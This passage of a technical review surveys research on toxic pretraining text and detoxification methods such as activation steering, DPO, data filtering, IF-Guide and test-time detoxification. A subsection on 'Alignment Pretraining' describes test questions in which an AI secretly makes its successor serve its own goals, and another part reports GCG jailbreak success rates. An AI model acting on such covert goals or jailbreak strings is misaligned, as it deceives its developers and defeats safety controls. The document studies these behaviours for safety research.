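After fine-tuning, the 10% model scored 4% lower than the clean model on ToxiGen and 8% lower on RealToxicityPrompts. After DPO, it scored 29% and 56% lower. Its loss was only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than the clean model's in both cases. The difference may be because fine-tuning by imitation gives the model no examples of what to avoid, while DPO lowers the relative probability of the worse answers. A model that represents toxicity well may generalise more easily from those answers. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

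Toxicity under steering was lowest in the model with 10% 4chan text and rose again in the models with more, although it stayed below the clean model's level. DPO followed a similar curve. Yet when Li and colleagues asked the untreated models whether ToxiGen texts were toxic, accuracy kept improving as the 4chan share grew. Beyond 10%, a model could be better at recognising toxic text but harder to steer away from it. The toy experiment does not predict the rise in toxicity, since entanglement there levelled off. The best share probably depends on model size and the amount of training, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment. They chose the 10% model because it did best in the steering test on ToxiGen, so its scores in that test may be slightly too favourable.

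### Comparing the models at equal loss

The same strong steering setting raised the clean model's loss by 0.28 (a 32% increase in perplexity) and the 10% model's by 0.61 (84%). The formula for inference-time intervention may explain part of this difference, because it scales each shift by the spread of the attention head's activations along the steering direction. If toxicity accounts for more of the variation in activations in a model trained on 4chan text, the same setting produces a larger shift.

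A fairer comparison therefore matches the models by loss:

| Approximate loss | Clean model | 10% model | ToxiGen, clean and 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, clean and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.64 | Weak steering (2.63) | Weak steering (2.65) | 36.30 and 16.25 | 24.83 and 20.09 |
| 2.87 | Strong steering (2.88) | Medium steering (2.85) | 19.82 and 8.19 | 13.33 and 14.28 |

On ToxiGen, the 10% model is far less toxic at both levels. On RealToxicityPrompts, it is almost 5 points less toxic than the clean model under light steering. At the higher loss, the clean model scores slightly better, but its loss is also slightly higher. A straight line between the clean model's medium and strong results gives a score of about 14.7 at a loss of 2.85, so the two models are roughly equally toxic at that loss.

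The advantage may last on ToxiGen because its toxic text resembles that on /pol/. Many /pol/ posts attack ethnic and other groups, as do ToxiGen's toxic statements, while RealToxicityPrompts contains more general swearing. Li and colleagues also trained their probes on ToxiGen. They probably took the steering directions from the same texts, in which case the ToxiGen test measures steering on the kind of text the directions came from.

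On RealToxicityPrompts, DPO gave the best result at a low loss, with the 10% model scoring 13.02 at a loss of 2.73. The clean model with medium steering had almost the same loss (2.72) but scored 20.41. On this dataset, the DPO results are better evidence that toxic pretraining text helps than the activation steering results are.

Unequal loss also makes a test against deliberate attacks harder to interpret. Li and colleagues used the GCG algorithm, which searches for strings of characters that make a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% of 200 requests with the clean model and 82% with the 10% model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The 15-request difference under steering could be due to chance. The 10% model was also much worse at predicting ordinary text under strong steering, and it may have failed to give usable harmful answers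 for that reason alone.

### What the clean model had read

The clean model was also trained on toxic text. Li and colleagues used about an eighth of C4. If they sampled it evenly, that portion contained roughly 280,000 toxic documents, based on Welbl and colleagues' estimate. The 10% model's training data added about 2 billion tokens of 4chan text, probably more than 15 times the amount of toxic text in the C4 portion.

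The experiment therefore compares pretraining on a little toxic text with pretraining on a lot. Strong steering halved the clean model's toxicity on both datasets, so the small amount of toxic text in C4 was enough to give it a usable toxicity direction. Steering might have much less effect on a model pretrained on no toxic text, and the results cannot confidently be extended to that case.

4chan text differs from C4 in more than toxicity. It consists of short, informal posts in which people argue with each other, and C4 contains far less of this. Some of the improvement might come from learning about online conversation in general. To rule this out, Li and colleagues would have needed to pretrain another set of models with the same amount of polite forum text in place of the 4chan posts.

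They also compared their approach with two earlier methods, MEDA and INST, which add toxicity labels to the pretraining text. MEDA attaches Perspective API's score to each passage, and INST adds a sentence before it that calls it toxic or non-toxic. To get harmless output, the user starts the prompt with the non-toxic label. On ToxiGen, MEDA scored 22.02 and INST 18.99, about as low as the clean model with strong steering, and both had a lower loss than that model. On RealToxicityPrompts, they scored 28.32 and 30.09, barely below the untreated clean model's 31.15. The 10% model with weak steering did better than both methods on both datasets and had a lower loss than either.

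Li and colleagues did not test self-debiasing, GeDi or DExperts. Of the methods they tested, prompting is the closest to self-debiasing, because both rely on the model's response to a description of toxic text. But they prompted the model for polite output, whereas self-debiasing prompts it for toxic output. The prompting result makes it plausible that self-debiasing would also work better on the 10% model. It provides little evidence about GeDi and DExperts, which get their knowledge of toxicity from helper models.

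### Later evidence

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication, at the same model size or larger. The nearest study is *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, about 25 times as much text as Li and colleagues used. One model's training data contained only text that a classifier had rated as safe. The other models' data also included harmful web pages rewritten with explanations of the danger, and examples of refusals, introduced either from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%.

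With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to complete harmful requests, and the models that switched after 20% or 60% were the least likely. Sam and colleagues regard this as complementing the 4chan result, but it only partly supports that result. Their models learned from explanations and refusals instead of raw abuse, and the safe-only model lacked both the harmful subject matter and the examples of how to refuse. They also measured compliance with harmful requests, which need not involve rude language.

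A second part of their experiment is closer to the methods in the preceding sections. For some models, they inserted a special tag at random points in harmful pretraining texts, so that the model learned to predict the tag when a text was harmful. During generation, the program follows ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half that the model rates most likely to be followed by the tag. This is a form of self-diagnosis learned in pretraining. It worked best when pretraining included the tagged texts from the start, and those models also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in their activations. Early exposure to harmful text without the tags improved the separation only slightly.

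The training data came from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). The paper's full set of measures lowered the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. These included filtering as well as rewriting and tagging, so the figure does not measure how much the models gained from reading about harmful subjects.

The order of a model's training data may also matter. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy was trained on harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers, and another on ordinary web text. After identical fine-tuning, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and by 24.0 points in the other.

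Essays and guidelines about good behaviour gave little or no such protection, which suggests that the harmful examples or the critiques mattered. The protection also disappeared when the harmful examples came earlier and ordinary text came last. This supports the 4chan result only indirectly, because Lu, Tang and Cavallaro measured how well refusals survive further training and used DPO to damage them. Li and colleagues used the same collection of preference data, and it made their models less toxic.

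Removing toxic text still looks like the better choice for a model that nobody will detoxify. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that deleting the toxic sentences, which made up 3.39% of the corpus, from the training data of small models significantly reduced bias and slightly harmed performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally, without an equal reduction in bias. These results agree with those from the untreated Olmo models, whose toxicity generally rose with the share of 4chan text.

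*Deep Ignorance* proposes a limit to the argument for including toxic text in pretraining. Its filtered models resisted attempts to restore dangerous biological knowledge, which seems to conflict with the finding that filtering out toxic text makes a model harder to control. The paper suggests that a model can pick up tendencies, such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests, without precise knowledge, so filtering does not reliably prevent them and exposure may help the model avoid them. Detailed scientific facts appear in relatively few documents, and a model cannot easily reconstruct them once those documents are removed. This explanation fits both sets of results, but the paper offers it as speculation.

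Developers may not need to filter out toxic text to avoid training a model to write it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps toxic passages in the training data but does not reward the model for predicting the toxic tokens. The model still has to predict the harmless tokens that follow, which requires it to use the toxic ones as context. In the paper's experiments, this improved the model's recognition of toxic content without making its output more toxic.

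A model trained this way would be a useful test of the methods that rely on the steered model's own knowledge. Activation steering might work well on it, because the model's activations should distinguish toxic from harmless text. Self-debiasing might still fail, because it needs the model to predict toxic words when prompted to, and the training does not teach it to make those predictions.

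## Filtered models that could still be controlled, and some that could not

Training on 4chan text made a model easier to steer away from toxic output, which suggests that developers can steer a model away from a kind of text only if the model knows it. Experiments on other filtered models give this idea mixed support. In one, filtering a subject out of the training data made it easier to train the model to refuse questions about it. In another, pretraining only on safe text made refusals less reliable.

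### Refusing questions about an unfamiliar subject

For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed medical text from a corpus of educational web pages, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their document filter dropped every page that a classifier labelled as medical. They also tried two ways of filtering individual tokens. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text but does not train the model to predict them. Token removal replaces them with a placeholder, so they never appear in the model's input.

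Token removal left the largest model with very little medical knowledge. An unfiltered model needed about a 7,000th of the computation to predict medical text equally well, and about a 30th to match a model trained with document filtering. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the token-removal model described cells dividing, and the loss-masking model listed bullying and social media as causes.

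The filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text. Rathi and Radford trained probes to classify individual tokens as medical or non-medical from each model's activations. The probes were only slightly less accurate on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

The researchers then tuned the chat-trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse common health questions but answer general requests. The token-removal model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no noticeable increase in refusals of general requests. The loss-masking model refused new health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model did. The document-filtered model refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

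Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model that has never read medical words can learn to refuse by separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, without understanding medicine. To check this, they trained probes to distinguish papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. The probes did much worse on token-filtered models than on unfiltered ones, although both kinds of model separated either subject from non-medical text about equally well. Filtered models evidently represent two unfamiliar subjects similarly. This test used only the smallest models, so larger ones might do better.

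The same explanation may account for the poor result with document filtering. About 77% of the pages in the corpus contained at least one medical token, but the document classifier labelled only 18% of pages as medical. The document-filtered model was therefore still trained on a good deal of medical vocabulary in pages about other things. It had less medical knowledge than the unfiltered model, but medical words were still too familiar to serve as a signal.

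Rathi and Radford point out that the result may not carry over to toxicity. Toxic text consists mostly of ordinary words in a hostile context. For example, "pig" can be an insult, but it also appears in harmless text about farms, so a model trained without any insults would still have seen the word. Most of the toxic statements in ToxiGen contain no slurs or swear words, so unfamiliar words would be little help in recognising them.

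Slurs are a possible exception. If a developer replaced every slur in the corpus with a placeholder, slurs would be unfamiliar to the model, and it might learn to refuse prompts that contain them. But it might also refuse prompts that contain other unfamiliar words, such as rare place names or new drug names. The medical experiment did not test this, because its general requests were not chosen to cover harmless subjects missing from the training data.

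Refusing is also a cruder form of control than most detoxification methods aim for. A model can refuse a health question once it detects the subject, but to continue an angry conversation without abuse, it has to distinguish between possible next words on the same subject, which is closer to telling neurology from infectious disease.

### Explanations in place of harmful text

Maini and colleagues tested whether a model can learn about harmful text without reading the original. They rated web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 and had other language models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, turn the harmful pages into new training text:

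- They rewrote pages rated 1 to 3 to keep the information and explain the harm. For example, a page displaying a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism.
- They turned pages rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why.
- They then turned those dialogues into educational articles about the ethics of the request.

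They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this material. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with. Each of the last three rows adds one ingredient to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
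| Moral explanations added | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model comply 5 points more often than training on everything. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the compliance rate the most, by 10.2 points. The moral explanations lowered it by only 5.1 points, less than the refusal dialogues did, although Maini and colleagues credit the explanations with the largest gain.

All these figures come from models that were trained further, first with instruction tuning that included examples of refusals, and then on ordinary maths problems, which tend to weaken refusals. Before the maths training, the model pretrained on unfiltered text and the model with the full set of safety measures both complied with almost no harmful requests. The table therefore mainly shows how well refusals last, since an unfiltered model can also learn to refuse well.

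The results suggest that knowledge about toxic text may partly replace toxic text itself in training. A model can learn that lynching was a racist crime, or that it should not help someone harass a colleague, from an explanation, without reading a racist tirade. Sam and colleagues, who used the same material, found that models that received it from the start or after 20% of pretraining were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests than models that received it later or never. The lower compliance of these earlier-exposed models with harmful requests was therefore not just a general habit of refusing.

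This is limited evidence, because the requests covered hacking, fraud and other harms that need not involve rude language, and the refusal dialogues trained the model directly on the skill being tested. A model might also learn that racism is hurtful without learning how a racist would finish a sentence. Some detoxification methods need the model only to distinguish harmful from harmless text, but self-debiasing needs it to predict particular words.

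Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote the replacement explanations, had been pretrained on ordinary web text and was given the harmful pages as input. The new model could be trained without the abusive text only because another model had processed it. The method resembles GeDi and DExperts in relying on a second model exposed to toxic text, although here that model contributes before pretraining rather than during decoding.

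Maini and colleagues also used the tag to test whether developers could leave such lessons until after pretraining. A model that learned the tag during pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests after the maths problems, compared with about 30% for one that first saw the tag during instruction tuning. Learning the distinction early therefore made it last longer. But the tag marks harmful passages, so this result is weak evidence about whether explanations alone are enough.

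### Accounts of misbehaving AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a partly similar pattern for text about AI systems. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them questions about how an AI assistant would act, each with an acceptable and a misaligned answer. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly make the successor serve the assistant's own goals.

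The unfiltered model chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected from guessing. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Keeping that text and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

The added documents covered the same situations as these questions, which gave that model an advantage. But it also did best on questions from AI safety textbooks for which Tice and colleagues had generated no documents. On those questions, it chose the misaligned answer 6% of the time, compared with 22% for the filtered model and 40% for the unfiltered one.

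Many of the added documents describe an AI system that considers misbehaving and decides against it. They present the bad option together with a reason to reject it, much like the rewritten pages of Maini and colleagues. Adding the documents to the filtered corpus worked about as well as adding them to the unfiltered one, so the original web text about misbehaving AI was apparently unnecessary once these documents were included.

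Tice and colleagues added documents in which AI systems misbehave to another model's training data. This raised the share of misaligned answers from 45% to 51%. After identical instruction and preference tuning, however, this model gave fewer misaligned answers than the unfiltered one, though more than the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. They suggest that this may be the same effect as in the 4chan experiment.

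The evidence for that is weak. They trained each model only once, and when they added the misaligned examples late in pretraining, the harm persisted through tuning. Filtering also improved behaviour in their experiment, whereas training only on safe pages made it worse in the experiment by Maini and colleagues. Whether filtering helps or hurts seems to depend on what the model would have learned from the removed text.

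### Knowledge and tendencies

*Deep Ignorance* speculates that filtering can remove precise knowledge, such as dangerous biology, but not propensities, such as a tendency to write abuse. The paper bases this on a comparison of separate studies and on new tests of the models that Maini and colleagues had released. In those tests, versions of a filtered model were not consistently harder to make harmful through further training than unfiltered ones, whereas the paper's own models, filtered for dangerous biology, were.

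Filtering probably affects knowledge and propensities differently only in degree. The strictest filter that Longpre and colleagues tested made a model much less toxic, so filtering does weaken a propensity, but it leaves much more of it than token removal leaves of medical knowledge.

The studies also measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether someone could restore the missing facts, while the 4chan experiment tested how far its researchers could reduce an unwanted behaviour. A filter could do well on the first test and badly on the second. Rathi and Radford ran both kinds of test on medicine. Token removal and document filtering both took away medical knowledge, but only document filtering made refusals harder to teach, so the type of filter matters too.

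A better test of the distinction would use the same method to filter both a body of knowledge and a tendency out of the same corpus, and then try to control the model on each. None of these experiments did that. The biology models could still use dangerous information when the prompt contained it. A model that had read no insults in pretraining might likewise learn something about them from examples in its prompt.

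### Training a model against toxic tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) kept toxic text in the corpus and trained the model not to produce it. To find the relevant tokens, they estimated how much each token influenced toxic continuations compared with harmless ones, much as Dixon and colleagues later did for whole comments. They selected the high-scoring tokens and their neighbors, up to 2% of the corpus.

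For a text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, of which the set $T$ is marked as toxic, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j \notin T} \log P(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log P(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

The first sum is the usual loss on unmarked tokens. The second has the opposite sign, so the loss falls when the model gives a toxic token less probability. With $\lambda = 1$, a toxic token with a probability of 0.20 contributes −1.6 to the loss, and lowering its probability to 0.01 reduces that contribution to −4.6. Under ordinary training, the same change would raise the loss by 3.

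This differs from filtering in what the model reads and what it learns to predict:

| Training method | Does the model read the toxic token? | Direct effect on that token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Yes | Raises it |
| Loss masking | Yes | None |
| Token removal | No | None |
| IF-Guide | Yes | Lowers it |

Coalson and colleagues pretrained several models on four passes through a billion tokens of OpenWebText. For Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, the next table shows toxicity probabilities on RealToxicityPrompts, scored by Detoxify, and perplexity on ordinary web text. Reward-augmented decoding uses a separate model to steer generation away from toxic tokens.

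| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 84.8% | 18.7 |
| Filtering by word list | 26.0% | 63.7% | 18.5 |
| Filtering with Detoxify | 20.1% | 51.3% | 18.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 17.4% | 69.2% | 19.1 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 2.2% | 25.4% | not given |
| IF-Guide | 2.9% | 10.1% | 22.2 |
| IF-Guide and reward-augmented decoding | 0.3% | 3.7% | not given |

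Across both kinds of prompt, IF-Guide lowered the toxicity probability from 59.1% to 6.5%, while filtering with Detoxify lowered it only to 35.7%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the penalty, because the filter also removed whole documents, whereas IF-Guide selected single tokens by their estimated influence.

The improvement came with a 19% rise in perplexity. Detoxify also helped choose the examples that defined toxicity for IF-Guide, which may have inflated the results. When measured with a classifier designed for implicit toxicity, the toxicity probability fell from 56.3% to 23.0%, which is a smaller improvement but still a large one.

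The same penalty on toxic tokens also works on models that have already been trained normally. When Coalson and colleagues applied it to ordinary pretrained models, using up to 800 million further tokens, the toxicity probability fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, while perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. This gave nearly the same protection as penalising toxic tokens from the start of training, with much less damage.

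Coalson and colleagues say that models trained with IF-Guide from the start lack toxic directions in their activations. If so, a model could produce very little toxic text without the kind of representation that inference-time intervention relies on. In a test that supports their description, they took 426 prompts that the ordinary model was about to continue with a toxic word, and read provisional predictions from every layer. In the IF-Guide model, the average probability of the toxic words stayed at or below 0.4% at every layer. In a model tuned with direct preference optimisation, it rose sharply from about layer 10 and ended at 13%, not much below the ordinary model's 16%.

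Another of their tests shows that the IF-Guide model still distinguishes toxic from harmless text. They subtracted the model's average final-layer activation for non-toxic prompts from its average for toxic ones, then added multiples of the difference during generation. In the ordinary model, changing the multiple from large and negative to large and positive raised toxicity from 0.47 to 0.69. In the IF-Guide model, positive multiples had no effect, but negative ones raised toxicity to 1.0, the maximum. Coalson and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a direction that suppresses toxicity.

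So the model does have a direction related to toxicity, but it works in reverse. A toxic prompt seems to move the model's activations in a direction that makes toxic words less likely, and pushing them back removes this protection. The effect may be so extreme because the penalty keeps rewarding the model for lowering the probability of toxic words, however low it already is.

IF-Guide therefore controls a model that knows about toxic text. The model was trained on every toxic passage in its corpus, and training taught it which tokens to avoid. Its low toxicity shows that a model can have this knowledge without tending to write toxic text. IF-Guide also makes ordinary activation steering risky, because inference-time intervention pushes activations towards the non-toxic average, and pushing them in that direction gave the IF-Guide model the highest possible toxicity score.

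## Which methods would fail without toxic text in pretraining

Researchers have tried some of the detoxification methods on models trained on partly filtered text. For a model that has never read any toxic text, the best way to predict whether a method would fail is to look at its formula.

### Three meanings of a clean base model

A base model might be called clean because its developers filtered the corpus with a blocklist or a classifier, or because it was never trained on hostile text. Many filters mainly remove pornography. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), one of these is Google's SafeSearch, which DeepMind used to filter Gopher's training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing "not safe for work" content but leaves tailored detection of individual harms for later.

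A model pretrained on blocklist-filtered data has usually still read plenty of hostile text. Longpre and colleagues found that a word blocklist removed 21% of C4 but lowered the model's toxicity probability on toxic prompts only to 74.7%. A classifier that removed about as much data lowered it to 65.2%.

The amount of toxic text left in a model's training data after classifier filtering depends on the threshold. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter removed every document that Perspective API scored above 0.05, which left 22% of C4. The resulting model still had a toxicity probability of 0.41 on toxic prompts, though people judged most of the highest-scoring continuations from strongly detoxified models to be harmless.

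A fully clean model would be pretrained on no hostile text, but its data might include text about hostility. HarmFormer, a classifier built by Mendu and colleagues, labels each page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. If a developer removed all the toxic pages and nothing else, the model could still learn from the topical pages that threats frighten people.

Every method described so far should have some effect on a model pretrained on blocklist-filtered text such as C4. T5 was good at self-diagnosis after pretraining on C4, and strong steering halved the toxicity of the C4 model that Li and colleagues trained. Filtering with a classifier should weaken the methods that use the steered model's own knowledge of toxic text. Methods are likely to fail outright only if the pretraining data contains no toxic text.

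### The methods compared

In the last column, "measured" means that someone has tested the method on a filtered model, and "deduced" means that the prediction follows from how the method works. For comparison, the table also includes output filtering, in which a program generates several continuations and returns the least toxic.

| Method | Source of the toxic signal | What the steered model must know | What a helper model must know | Labels needed | Expected result on a clean base model |
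|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-debiasing | Steered model, invited to write toxic text | Which words the invitation makes more likely | No helper | None | Fully clean: no useful effect (deduced) |
| Reversed prompt (ROSE) | Steered model, told to be disrespectful | How a disrespectful answer would read | No helper | None | Fully clean: no targeted effect on insults (deduced) |
| Toxification reversal | Steered model's activations after toxic and polite introductions | What the word "toxic" has in common with real abuse | No helper | None | Fully clean: pushes in an irrelevant direction (deduced) |
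| Inference-time intervention | Labelled texts and the steered model's activations | Some difference between toxic and harmless text | No helper | Toxic and harmless texts | Blocklist-filtered: works (measured). Fully clean: weaker, may fail (deduced) |
| GeDi | Helper tuned on labelled comments | Nothing about toxicity | Which words are typical of toxic comments | Toxic and harmless comments | Fully clean: works with an unfiltered helper, uncertain with a clean one (deduced) |
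| DExperts | Expert and anti-expert tuned on labelled comments | Nothing about toxicity | Which words are typical of toxic comments | Toxic comments, ideally harmless ones too | Same as GeDi (deduced) |
| Output filtering | Outside classifier | Nothing about toxicity | No helper | Those used to train the classifier | Classifier-filtered: works (measured). Fully clean: works (deduced) |
| Test-time detoxification | Outside toxicity score | Nothing about toxicity | No helper | Those used to train the scorer | Fully clean: works (deduced) |

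Self-debiasing, ROSE and toxification reversal should fail first, because they rely on the steered model for everything except the user's description of the unwanted text.

Welbl and colleagues measured how strict filtering affects the predictions these methods use. On the least toxic documents, the filtered model's loss was 0.17 per token higher than the ordinary model's. On documents that scored at least 0.5 for toxicity, it was 0.90 higher, so the filtered model gave tokens about 40% of the probability the ordinary model did, on a geometric average. An unfiltered model a third of the size had about the same overall loss as the filtered model, but its loss on toxic documents was only 0.29 above the ordinary model's. Filtering therefore specifically damaged the model's ability to predict toxic text, which self-debiasing depends on.

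Toxification reversal might still work where self-debiasing fails if the model had read explanations of abuse but very little abuse itself. The word "toxic" could then shift the model's activations in a relevant direction even though the model could not predict particular insults.

Inference-time intervention should keep working longer as toxic text is removed from pretraining, because labelled examples identify the toxic texts and the model only has to respond to them differently than to other texts. The best evidence on classifier-filtered models comes from PPLM, which also depends on labels and the steered model's own representations. Welbl and colleagues applied PPLM and output filtering to both of their models, and the table gives the resulting toxicity probabilities.

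| Model and method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary C4 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary C4, PPLM | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary C4, output filter | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Strictly filtered C4 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Strictly filtered C4, PPLM | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Strictly filtered C4, output filter | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

PPLM's classifier had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.73 on the filtered model, down from 0.78 on the ordinary model. But PPLM lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts by 47% on the filtered model, compared with 43% on the ordinary one. It had little effect on either model with toxic prompts. So the classifier can get somewhat worse at recognizing toxicity without making steering much weaker. However, the filtered model was still trained on 78 million web documents, and Perspective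 API will have missed some of the hostile ones.

These methods would probably work less well on a model pretrained without any toxic text. The token-filtered models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* could tell medical text from other text because medical text was unfamiliar to them. Unfamiliarity would be less useful for recognizing insults, since most use familiar words.

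Harmless text from the same source does not seem to be a substitute for toxic text. Wang and colleagues, who train models to understand toxic text without generating it, tested this on OLMo 1B, whose developers had rigorously filtered its corpus for toxicity. They replaced part of the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining with 212 million tokens of toxic Reddit documents, then trained probes to recognise toxic news comments. The original OLMo did worst, and a version trained on only the harmless sentences from Reddit did no better.

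This partly answers the objection that the 4chan models might have benefited from informal conversation in general. But the harmless sentences came to only 97 million tokens, and the experiment measured recognition rather than steering.

GeDi and DExperts should work on a model pretrained without any toxic text if the helper models that steer its output were trained from a model whose pretraining data was unfiltered. For helpers that also start from a model pretrained without toxic text, the closest evidence comes from Longpre and colleagues, who fine-tuned models pretrained on filtered data to detect toxicity. On the Pile, a collection of books, papers and web text, their strictest filter lowered detection by only 2.7% on average, about half the loss on C4.

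But those detectors classified whole texts. A helper has to identify which next word would make a text toxic, and filtering may harm that ability more. A developer whose helper was pretrained on filtered text would be wise to use all 160,000 toxic comments that Liu and colleagues had, instead of the 650 that were enough for a helper made from GPT-2.

### Detoxification by an outside score

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, go further than GeDi and DExperts by leaving out the helper as well. They change only the prompt's embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts tokens before processing them. In GPT-2 Large, each embedding has 1,280 numbers. The program works as follows:

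1. The model continues the prompt, and Perspective API scores the continuation.
2. The program makes several copies of the embeddings (eight for GPT-2) and adds different random noise to each. The model continues every copy, and Perspective API scores the results.
3. From the changes in score, the program estimates the direction in which toxicity rises, and moves the embeddings a fixed distance the opposite way.
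4. If the embeddings now point too far away from the originals, the program pulls them back.
5. It stops when the score falls below 0.5, or after ten rounds.

The estimate in step 3 is

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

Here $X$ is the prompt's embeddings, $\Phi(X)$ is the toxicity score of the continuation, $U_i$ is a random noise pattern, $\mu$ is the size of the noise and $N$ is the number of copies.

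Suppose the original continuation scores 0.8 and $\mu$ is 0.1. One noise pattern lowers the score to 0.6 and another raises it to 0.9. Dividing each change by $\mu$ gives weights of −2 and 1. The program moves the embeddings towards the pattern that lowered the score and, half as strongly, away from the pattern that raised it. The changes are so small that converting the embeddings back into tokens gives the original prompt.

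Saglam and Kalogerias tested the method on 1,199 very difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They used GPT-2 Large to generate three continuations of each prompt with little randomness, and measured the continuations' perplexity with a larger GPT-2.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 63.9% | 0.591 | 4.13 |
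| DExperts | 56.2% | 0.527 | 4.18 |
| Toxification reversal | 32.1% | 0.334 | 6.63 |
| GeDi | 25.0% | 0.297 | 7.46 |
| Reward-augmented decoding (β = 50) | 12.0% | 0.209 | 5.50 |
| *DESTEIN* | 6.2% | 0.116 | 8.72 |
| Test-time detoxification | 0.3% | 0.156 | 5.53 |

The 0.3% is less impressive than it looks because the program searches until Perspective API gives a score below 0.5, and the test counts scores above 0.5 from the same service. When Detoxify scored the same continuations, average maximum toxicity was 0.114, barely better than the 0.121 for reward-augmented decoding at similar perplexity. The advantage was much larger on Qwen3-4B, at 0.091 against 0.237.

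Saglam and Kalogerias also did not compare their method with output filtering. An average search on GPT-2 took 3.2 rounds, or nearly 30 scored continuations, so a useful comparison would be how often the least toxic of 30 ordinary samples would have passed. The search took an average of 4.4 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.6 for reward-augmented decoding.

When the model samples continuations with ordinary randomness, the score of a single continuation is too noisy to guide the search, so the program averages the scores of eight. In that setting, the share of prompts for which GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 99.1% to zero, but perplexity rose from 7.66 to 13.98.

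As in the earlier comparison, GeDi did better than DExperts on toxic prompts but had higher perplexity, so this finding no longer depends on a single experiment.

The program works "without learning anything," as the title says, but Perspective API learned from people's labels. The steered model needs no knowledge of toxicity, provided that small changes to its input can lead it to a harmless continuation. This should be easier and take less compute with a model pretrained without toxic text. Llama 3.1-8B needed 3.15 rounds on the difficult prompts but 1.14 on AttaQ, a set of prompts on which it was rarely toxic.

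The weak point is the scorer, whose errors about dialect would carry over into the search. Saglam and Kalogerias guided the search only with Perspective API, which Jigsaw is about to close, but any continuous score should work in principle.

### When failure would matter

A model pretrained on text filtered for toxicity needs less detoxification. The strictly filtered model from Welbl and colleagues had a toxicity probability of 0.04 without a prompt, so little toxicity would remain if a detoxification method failed.

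Filtering reduces toxicity less when the prompt is toxic. The filtered model was about ten times as likely to produce toxic text after a toxic prompt as without one, while the ordinary C4 model was about five times as likely. The remaining problem therefore arises mostly when someone pastes in an abusive message or tries to provoke the model. Gehman and colleagues similarly found that further training on clean text made unprompted toxicity rarer but did not prevent toxic answers to prompts.

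Later tuning could also undo the effect of filtering. If a company tunes a model pretrained on filtered text on its customers' messages, some of those messages will contain insults, and the model may learn to imitate them. Self-debiasing might then start to work, but it would still fail if the model learned the insults without connecting them with the description "hateful language". No published experiment seems to have tested this.

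Losing knowledge of toxic text matters most when the model's job involves such text. A moderation model has to recognise abuse, and an assistant may have to tell a tenant whether a landlord's letter is a threat. GeDi, DExperts and outside scorers cannot give the model this understanding, because they change only what it writes.

### The case for filtering anyway

Filtering pretraining data is attractive mainly because it combines well with outside methods. In the experiment by Welbl and colleagues, output filtering left much less toxicity with the model trained on strictly filtered data than with the ordinary one. A developer who plans to use an outside classifier loses little if self-debiasing stops working.

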